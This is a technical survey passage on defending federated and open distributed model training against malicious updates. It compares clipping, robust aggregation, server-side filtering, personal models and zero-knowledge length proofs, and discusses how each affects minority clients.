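ARC does well in these tests because it limits how far attackers can move the model. Since k is at least f, at least one of the k + 1 longest updates is honest, so τ never exceeds the length of the longest honest update. Allouah and colleagues prove that the aggregated update can't be longer than that either. Rules without ARC lack this property. If honest gradients are short at the starting model, as they usually are with standard initial parameters, attackers can't make the first steps large, and the model stays where honest gradients remain fairly short.

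The lower bound on the error of every algorithm grows without limit as the malicious share approaches the breakdown point, which is one sixth when B² = 4. Allouah and colleagues prove that ARC keeps the error finite there, and that with a good start the breakdown point rises to one half. ARC can do better than the lower bound without contradicting it because the bound does not assume a good start.

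But the guaranteed error is still large. For B² = 4, the theorem improves on the lower bound only for malicious shares between 16.65% and 16.67%. The squared gradient it guarantees is at least about 42G². For comparison, the lower bound at a malicious share of 10% is G²/16. The theorem explains why training need not collapse near the breakdown point, but it does not predict the accuracy in the experiments.

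In a further test that supports the explanation, Allouah and colleagues multiplied the initial parameters by factors from 1 to 5, with one attacker and very different clients. At a factor of 1, ARC improved accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The improvement was noticeably smaller from a factor of 4, and at a factor of 5 accuracy was around 10% with or without ARC. Training without attackers also failed at a factor of 5, so this result is not evidence of a weakness specific to ARC.

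### Does ARC have "no downside"?

Allouah and colleagues conclude from the worst-case theory that there is "no downside to incorporating ARC". This is true of how the error scales, but not of the constants. With three attackers among 30 clients, B² = 4 and a rule with the best possible κ of 0.125, κB² is 0.5. Training has a guarantee because this is below 1. Adding ARC raises the proven κ to 0.375 and κB² to 1.5, so the guarantee no longer applies. The actual error may be no worse, but the theory does not show that.

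The experiments do not settle how minority clients fare, because they report only overall accuracy. Some of the results still rule out severe harm to large groups. If the ten digits are about equally common in the test data, an overall accuracy of 98% means that no digit can be much below 80%. But the model could reach 98% even if it had stopped recognising barred sevens. With ten kinds of photo, a model could reach 60% while getting every photo of four kinds wrong.

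The aggregation rule applied after ARC can also reduce a minority client's influence. The trimmed mean or the geometric median may discount a minority client whose update ARC did not clip, and because the combination has a finite κ, it must give no weight to up to f clients when all the others agree. For an operator who already uses such a rule, the fair comparison is between the rule with and without ARC, and the evidence on that comparison favours ARC. ARC followed by such a rule could harm minority clients more than plain averaging after clipping at a generous fixed threshold.

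### Clipping changes between rounds

When the server draws only a few clients per round, malicious clients can outnumber honest ones by chance. If 20% of all clients are malicious and the server draws ten, this happens in about one round in 160. No rule that uses only the current updates can then identify the honest group. Clipping still prevents the model from moving more than τ in such a round, but if τ is large enough to avoid clipping minority clients' updates, that can be a long way.

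*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) therefore clips the change in each client's gradient since the previous round. A client computes its gradient at the new model and at the old one and sends the difference. The server clips these differences, combines them with a robust rule and adds the result to its running estimate g of the average gradient:

g_new = g + robust combination of clip(difference from client i)

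For honest clients, these differences are small when the model moves slowly. If each client's gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves, setting τ to that bound leaves every honest client's difference unclipped.

In the two-group example, the method removes the minority's disadvantage. The groups' gradients are x and x − 10. When the model moves from 1.0 to 0.9, both gradients change by −0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 treats the groups alike. Clipping whole gradients would require a threshold of 9 to avoid harming the minority. Even if attackers filled an entire round, they could shift the estimate by only 0.1. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) presents the method as proof that a server can be robust while drawing only some clients per round.

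The running estimate has to start from whole gradients, and the server occasionally returns to them to stop errors from accumulating. Clients' whole gradients can differ much more than the changes in them, so in those rounds it is again hard to distinguish minority clients from attackers with the robust rule. Real clients' losses also differ in curvature, so a minority client whose gradient changes faster than the others' could still lose influence, either because τ is too low or because the robust rule treats that change as an outlier.

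Clipping changes in client momentum can harm training even without attackers. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) trained a photo classifier with 20 honest clients, about half of whom took part in each round. They tested a version of the method that clips these changes. Even with the best of three thresholds (1, 10 and 100), it had the highest loss and the lowest accuracy of the four methods compared, whether or not the clients' data were similar. They attribute this to clipping bias and say that the threshold needs a careful search.

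The result is stronger evidence against the momentum version than against the original method. The method's inventors proposed the momentum version for deep learning without a proof, and the three thresholds were fixed instead of shrinking with the model's movements. The original method has a proof but needs large batches or full gradients, which take a lot of computation for deep networks.

Otsuka and colleagues propose that the server store each client's latest momentum vector and aggregate all the stored vectors in every round, including those of clients it did not sample. The server multiplies old vectors by a factor slightly below 1 each round so that stale information fades. The attackers' share of the aggregated vectors then never exceeds their share of the whole population, and a minority client keeps some influence in rounds it misses. The amount of influence depends on the robust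 rule the server applies to the stored vectors.

The test used 25 clients, five of them malicious. With each client taking part in a tenth of the rounds, attackers would outnumber honest clients in about 7% of rounds. Two standard methods collapsed in the first pass through the data, clipping changes in momentum was stable but less accurate, and the method with stored momentum did best in most settings. The theory does not cover this case, because with the paper's example value for the rule's constant, c = 10, it requires a malicious share below about 0.2%, and the share in the test was 20%. The server must also store one full-length vector per client, which is feasible for 25 clients but not for a billion phones.

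### Ignoring distant updates

Clipping lets an outlier keep some influence however far away it is. The truncated-quadratic rule of Wang and colleagues takes that influence away. Like centred clipping, it starts from a reference point v and repeatedly moves it towards the clients' vectors:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v), counting only clients with ‖x_i − v‖ ≤ τ

A vector just inside the threshold counts in full, and one just outside counts for nothing.

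Wang and colleagues object that distant attackers always bias centred clipping. Their formula gives a squared error of 0.125 times the honest variance when a tenth of the clients are malicious and all push in the same direction. This equals f/(n − 2f), the smallest coefficient that any rule can guarantee. The truncated-quadratic rule avoids this error when attackers stay outside the threshold, but attackers just inside it shift the result as much as they would under clipping. The two rules also have the same proven coefficient, 1 at δ = 0.1.

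For a distant honest group, the rule is all or nothing. In theory, the threshold is

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (honest variance + squared distance from v to the honest mean)

Suppose the honest clients form two groups, with identical updates within each group, and v starts at the honest mean. The threshold then includes the smaller group only if it makes up at least a fraction δ of the honest clients. With δ = 0.1, a group of 12% counts in full on that pass and a group of 8% does not count at all. A larger minority increases the honest variance, which widens the threshold enough to include that minority.

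The practical version is harsher on the minority because the server doesn't know the honest mean or variance. It estimates them from the median of each coordinate and the median distance from that median, which a minority barely affects. In the two-group example, the estimated mean is the majority's update and the estimated variance is zero. The minority then has no effect, however large it is, and the model settles at 0, whereas clipping at τ = 2 leaves it at 0.22.

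Experiments on handwritten digits show the benefit and a possible drawback. The table gives accuracy when seven of 20 clients are attackers and the data are moderately unequal. The Huber rule is the equivalent of centred clipping.

| Attack | Huber rule | Truncated-quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long vectors based on the honest average | 81.5% | 96.5% |
| Bit-flipping | 9.8% | 95.4% |
| Flipped labels | 86.9% | 96.8% |
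| Bias hidden within honest variation | 94.3% | 91.5% |
| Copies of an honest client | 96.0% | 94.1% |

The truncated-quadratic rule was far better against blatant attacks and 2 to 3 points worse against the two attacks that stay within the range of honest updates. Discarding some honest vectors could explain the small loss, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many vectors the rule discarded or whose they were. They also made the first attack in the table stronger than in earlier work, with vectors about 5.6 times as long as the honest average, which suits a rule designed to reject distant vectors.

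### Trusted data on the server

A server with some data of its own can judge an update by its effect on the model as well as by its length. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026), the server scores each update by its estimated improvement to the model on the server's data, with a penalty for length, and discards the worst-scoring half. It combines the rest by their geometric median, clips the result to τ = 1, and then trains the model briefly on its own data.

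Here clipping applies to the combined update rather than to each client's update. This limits the damage in rounds where attackers are a majority, but it does not change the clients' relative weights. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that too low a threshold also limits honest clients, and intend the server's own training to make up for that.

The server's data can be small and imperfect. Mai and colleagues generated 900 images of letters and digits in a cursive computer font for the handwriting task, and took 900 images from another collection for the photo task. Models trained on these images alone reached only about 22% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the more unequal of two data splits, when attackers either reversed their updates or trained on wrong labels.

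| Data and method | No attackers | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, neither | 85.0% | 81.5% | 4.8% |
| Handwriting, filter only | 84.1% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| Handwriting, filter and server training | 83.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Photos, neither | 71.4% | 61.4% | 11.8% |
| Photos, filter only | 67.4% | 52.0% | 11.8% |
| Photos, filter and server training | 67.8% | 64.7% | 44.6% |

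With both steps, the model kept learning even when most clients were malicious, which no method based on the clients' updates alone can guarantee. Without attackers, the same protection lowered the model's performance by 1.5 points on handwriting and 3.6 on photos. The filter by itself made results worse when 30% of clients were malicious, probably because it discarded many honest updates.

Whether minority clients benefit depends on what the server's data contain. If the data lack sevens written with a bar, the filter may discard updates from people who write them that way. In the photo experiment, the clients had pictures of frogs but the server did not. A client with many frog pictures could easily have scored badly, but Mai and colleagues report only overall accuracy. An attacker can also exploit gaps in the server's data, because a backdoor on the missing kinds of input need not lower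 an update's score.

### A personal model for each client

All the methods so far try to produce one good model for everyone. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, let each client keep a second model of its own. The server trains the shared model w as usual, with or without clipping. Client i also trains a personal model v_i to minimise

(loss of v_i on its own data) + (λ/2)‖v_i − w‖²

The number λ sets how closely the personal model is held to the shared one. At λ = 0 the client learns only from its own data, and with a very large λ it uses the shared model.

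Personal models reduce the harm that clipping does to the minority, even if the shared model doesn't improve. In the two-group example, clipping at τ = 2 moves the shared model from 1 to 0.22, further from the 10 that suits the minority. With λ = 1, a minority client's personal model lies halfway between its own best value and the shared model, so clipping moves it only from 5.5 to 5.11. With λ = 0.1, clipping moves it from 9.18 to 9.11. Attackers' influence on a personal model shrinks by the same factor, because they can affect it only through the shared model.

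A small λ has a price when a client has few examples, since its own data are then a poor guide. For a simple problem in which each client estimates one number, Li and colleagues derive the best value. Without attackers it is

λ = (noise variance of one example) / (number of examples × variance between clients)

If the noise variance is 1 and the variance between clients is 0.1, the best λ is 1 for a client with ten examples and 0.1 for one with 100. The best λ is lower under stronger attacks. The formula gives clients with the same amount of data the same λ, although an unusual client would do better with a smaller one. In the experiments, clients therefore choose λ using their own held-out data. Those with fewer than four held-out examples use a fixed value, so the clients with the least data cannot tune λ.

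Li and colleagues tested the method on handwriting data split by writer. The table gives average accuracy across honest clients. In the boosting attack, malicious clients multiply their updates to dominate the average of all updates.

| Method | 20% with wrong labels | 80% with wrong labels | 10% boosting | 20% boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 62.0% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| Shared model with clipping | 79.1% | 40.8% | 79.5% | 6.1% |
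| Ditto | 80.3% | 66.9% | 69.5% | 65.0% |
| Ditto with clipping | 81.0% | 64.5% | 81.3% | 67.2% |

Clipping and personal models work well together. When 10% of clients were boosting attackers, clipping provided most of the protection. At 20%, clipping failed, but the personal models still reached 67.2% accuracy, about 5 points more than clients achieved by training alone. But when 80% of clients had wrong labels, adding clipping to Ditto lowered accuracy slightly.

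Without attackers, personal models raised average accuracy from 80.4% to 83.4% and reduced the standard deviation between clients from 11 to 9 points. This suggests that poorly served clients gained, but the standard deviation does not show which clients improved. A competing method gives more weight to clients with high losses to make one shared model fairer. Without attackers, it did about as well as plain averaging. When 20% of clients had wrong labels, its accuracy fell to 63.6%, compared with 77.3% for plain averaging. Clients with wrong labels also have high losses, so they received extra weight too.

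Training the finished shared model a little further on each client's data is simpler and provides much of the benefit. It gave 81.5% without attackers, although Ditto did better under attack. It also suits systems in which a phone may take part only once, because the phone does not have to keep a personal model between rounds.

Personal models don't correct errors in the shared model. Someone who writes barred sevens and installs the app after training starts with the clipped model and has to supply enough examples to correct any errors it makes on them. Li and colleagues also left backdoors to future work. A client with no examples of the inputs that trigger a backdoor lacks the data to train it away.

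## Clipping under secure aggregation and in open training runs

A server can clip only the updates it can read. An individual update can reveal a lot about the client's data, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects honest clients' privacy, but it also hides an attacker's boosted update.

### Why the server cannot clip

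A common protocol hides updates behind random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients want to send 3, 5 and −1 for some parameter. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for clients 1 and 2, 17 for clients 1 and 3, and 62 for clients 2 and 3, the server receives 60, 27 and −80. The sum is 7, which is correct, but the server can't work out what any one client wanted to send.

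The server could still clip the sum of the updates, but that would leave an attacker's share of it unchanged. Clients can clip their own updates before masking them, but an attacker can skip this step.

### Proving the length of a hidden update

The usual remedy is to make every client prove that its update is short enough. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, designed a protocol that works as follows:

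1. The server announces the threshold τ.
2. Each client trains, clips its own update and rounds the values to small integers.
3. The client sends a commitment to each value. A commitment hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later, and the server can add commitments together without opening them.
4. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update is shorter than τ. Such a proof convinces the server that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about the update.
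5. The server checks the proof. If it fails, the server discards the update and flags the client as corrupt.
6. The server adds up the remaining commitments and, with the clients' help, removes the combined mask to read the sum.

Step 4 is harder than it looks because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Suppose numbers wrap at 101 and τ is 3, so the squared length must stay below 9. The update (10, 1) has a squared length of 101, which wraps to 0 and would pass the check. The client must therefore also prove that no single value exceeds 3. The squares of two such values add up to at most 18, which is too small to wrap.

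The proof covers only the vector's length, not how the client produced it. An attacker can still send any vector shorter than τ, so the check limits its influence as much as ordinary clipping does and leaves the same gaps in protection. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one attacker in every round and a threshold of 1.5 times the median update length. A backdoor on common sevens stayed below 10% success, but one on European-style sevens, which few clients had, reached 50% after 75 rounds.

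### Computing and bandwidth costs

For an update with 262,000 parameters, the proof in *RoFL* took a client 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slow one. The client had to upload 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client.

A faster variant limits the update's largest single value instead of its length. The server picks a random subset of values to check after the client has committed to all of them, which cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. This limit is much looser, because an update of 262,000 values that are each as large as B has a length of about 512 times B. Random checking does not work for a limit on length, because a single unchecked value could make the sum wrap around.

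*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check each other. Each client splits its update into pieces that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined, and sends one piece to every other client. The clients jointly check the proof that each update is within the length limit and add up their pieces of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs only the total. This works if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. It also allows public checks other than length. The drawback is high bandwidth use, since every client sends a piece as large as its update to every other client.

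Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, reduced the bandwidth by committing to the whole update at once instead of value by value. They compared what each client has to send when it proves a limit on its largest value:

| Method | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain update, no protection | 31 KB | 0.7 MB |
| ACORN, stops after a failed proof | 47 KB | 1.0 MB |
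| ACORN, excludes the cheating client | 365 KB | 1.4 MB |
| RoFL | Over 2 MB | Over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB |

(Bell and colleagues extrapolated the smaller RoFL figure and the larger EIFFeL figure.)

*RoFL* and *ACORN* also report complete training runs on the same four tasks with a true length limit. The next table gives their resource use as a multiple of that for secure aggregation without proofs.

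| Parameters | RoFL, time | RoFL, bandwidth | ACORN, time | ACORN, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 63 | 36 | 5.5 | 1.05 |
| 62,000 | 153 | 37 | 21 | 1.02 |
| 273,000 | 106 | 36 | 4.8 | 1.01 |
| 818,000 | 6 | 37 | 1.8 | 1.01 |

The times are not strictly comparable, because those for *RoFL* cover whole rounds and those for *ACORN* cover only the client's computing. Still, *ACORN* nearly eliminates the extra bandwidth, so most of the remaining overhead is computing. The multiple is lowest for the largest model mainly because that model already takes so long to train. Lycklama and colleagues also reduced the time for the 273,000-parameter model to about 10 times the baseline by compressing updates, but this lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%.

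The *ACORN* figures in the second table are for the version that stops the round when a proof fails, which gives attackers an easy way to block training. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and each round draws 500 clients, about 39% of rounds include at least one attacker who could stop the round. The other version removes the cheating client and continues, but it needs more exchanges between the server and the clients, 9 to 13 per sum with 1,000 clients.

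*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reduces this to three. Each client encrypts its update with a short key and shares the key among a committee of other clients. The server discards updates with invalid proofs and adds up the rest, and the committee reveals only the sum of the keys, which is enough to decrypt the total. Clients do about 1.6 times as much computing as in the version of *ACORN* that excludes cheating clients, but summing is up to 8.9 times faster overall because the server spends less time waiting for replies. The tests go up to about 16,000 parameters, and Ma and colleagues say that large language models are out of scope.

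If several servers share the work and do not collude, the proofs can be much more efficient. *PINE* (2023) gives an exact length check for this setting. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the setting unrealistic for federated learning, since a company would need an independent partner willing to do an equal share of the computing. Lycklama and colleagues heard from people in the industry that organisations had struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit.

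### Rejecting long updates

An honest client with a long update fares the same as under ordinary clipping if its software knows τ and shortens the update before making the proof. Otherwise the server rejects the update and the client loses all of its influence. In the two-group example, where the best model is 0 for 90% of clients and 10 for the rest, a threshold of 2 leaves the model at 0.22 if minority clients clip their own updates, but at 0 if they send them at full length. *RoFL* would also flag the clients that send full-length updates as corrupt.

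*EIFFeL* guarantees that the server accepts every honest client's update, but it defines an honest client as one that follows the protocol and whose update passes the check. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reason that a client can run the public check itself and has no incentive to take part if its update would fail. The guarantee therefore does not cover a writer of barred sevens whose update is too long.

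Client-side clipping avoids the problem, so a server that uses length proofs should include clipping in the standard client software. The client also has to check the length after rounding, because rounding can push an update that was just under the threshold over it.

### Thresholds based on other clients' lengths

Adaptive thresholds are harder to use here because the server does not see the length of each client's update. Lycklama and colleagues let each client report the length of its update and set τ to the median report times a multiplier, 1.5 in most of their tests. Clients do not have to prove that their reports are true, because the median tolerates false reports from fewer than half of the clients. The reports reveal something about each client, but they consider the loss of privacy marginal and note that cryptographic methods can approximate a median without revealing the lengths.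 Alternatively, the server can train on public data and use the length of its own update as a guide for setting τ.

The server has to announce the clipping threshold τ before clients can make their proofs. If τ is based on the median update length in the current round, clients need an extra exchange with the server to report their lengths and receive the threshold.

The multiplier strongly affects minority clients. In the two-group example, any value below 9 lets τ shrink with the majority's updates until the model reaches 0. A multiplier above 9 lets the model settle at the best compromise, 1, but also lets attackers send updates more than nine times the median length. The tests with a multiplier of 1.5 found almost no loss of overall accuracy, but that doesn't show how well the model worked for small groups.

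Centred clipping around the previous round's aggregate can be adapted to secure aggregation with little change, because everyone knows the reference point and a client can prove how far its update is from that point. Adaptive robust clipping could set its threshold from the update lengths that clients report, but it then applies a robust rule such as the trimmed mean, which needs the individual updates. Lycklama and colleagues consider such rules impractical on hidden updates because they require too much computation.

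### Language models trained by strangers

Length proofs are also far too slow for large language models. At *ACORN*'s speed per parameter, a proof for a model with 72 billion parameters would take a laptop about eight months per round. Projects that train such models over the internet don't need secure aggregation, because the participants contribute computing power instead of private data and can publish their updates.

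*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train without approval. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, each expected to have at least eight high-end data-centre GPUs. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model.

A program called a validator chose which participants' updates to use. It measured the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying each participant's update, and ranked participants by the improvement over many rounds. It also checked that updates arrived on time and started from the current model. To catch copying, it compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. An update that helped more with the other text received a negative score.

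The validator tests only some participants in each round, so an attacker may contribute before its score falls. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced the validator in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They give the example of one enormous update that disrupts training even if the system includes it only once. In their first run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they therefore scaled every selected update to the same length before averaging. *Covenant-72B* scales updates relative to their median length, so that no participant can dominate.

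### How scaling differs from clipping

Clipping only shortens updates, while scaling to a common length also lengthens short ones. If five updates have lengths 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 4, clipping at the median shortens the 4 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Scaling them all to the median also lengthens the 0.5 to 1. An attacker can move the average equally far under both rules, but scaling gives a weak or noisy update as much weight as any other.

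Scaling all updates to one length is the same as clipping them at the length of the shortest, apart from the overall step size. It is therefore the tightest form of clipping, and it leaves the model at 0 in the two-group example. In a network of phones, this rule could prevent minority clients from influencing the model.

Clipping does much less harm in open training runs because honest updates are already similar. Each participant in *Covenant-72B* trained on about 12 million tokens (short pieces of text) per round, drawn from a common collection of web text. Samples that large differ little by chance, which is the reason the 2025 paper gives for not expecting valid updates to differ much in length. In simulations where everyone cooperated, scaling did not affect training. Phone users and hospitals, by contrast, train on their own data, which differ from other participants' data in the same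 way every round.

The validator also discourages minority clients from taking part. A participant who trained on their own unusual text would probably improve the model less on the assigned text and so score badly. This test is reasonable when the aim is to learn from a fixed collection, but on a phone network it would exclude many of the people whose data the model lacks.

With about 17 updates per round, each participant has roughly 6% of the total weight, far more than the share of malicious clients that seems realistic in a phone network. Scaling updates to equal length therefore gives limited protection on its own, and much depends on how the validator selects updates. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023. Scaling evidently did not prevent successful training, but the score does not measure resistance to attack.

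Another approach is to control the participants' software. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an open run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. A gatekeeper verified each participant's software package before admitting the machine. If such a check is reliable, participants' own software can enforce a length limit without any proof, but an attacker who gets around the check can exceed the limit.

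### Documented use

The two training runs by Lidin and colleagues are documented cases of live systems that limit the length of participants' updates. Both runs did this to stop one participant from dominating, and they scaled updates instead of clipping them at a threshold. The 2025 run gave every update the same length, and the 2026 run scaled updates using the median length.

Bell and colleagues cite large deployments of secure aggregation in federated learning on private data, for predictive typing, but a system can use secure aggregation without limiting the length of client updates. None of the 14 platforms in the 2026 survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues lists norm clipping as a protection against malicious updates, though some may still clip for differential privacy.
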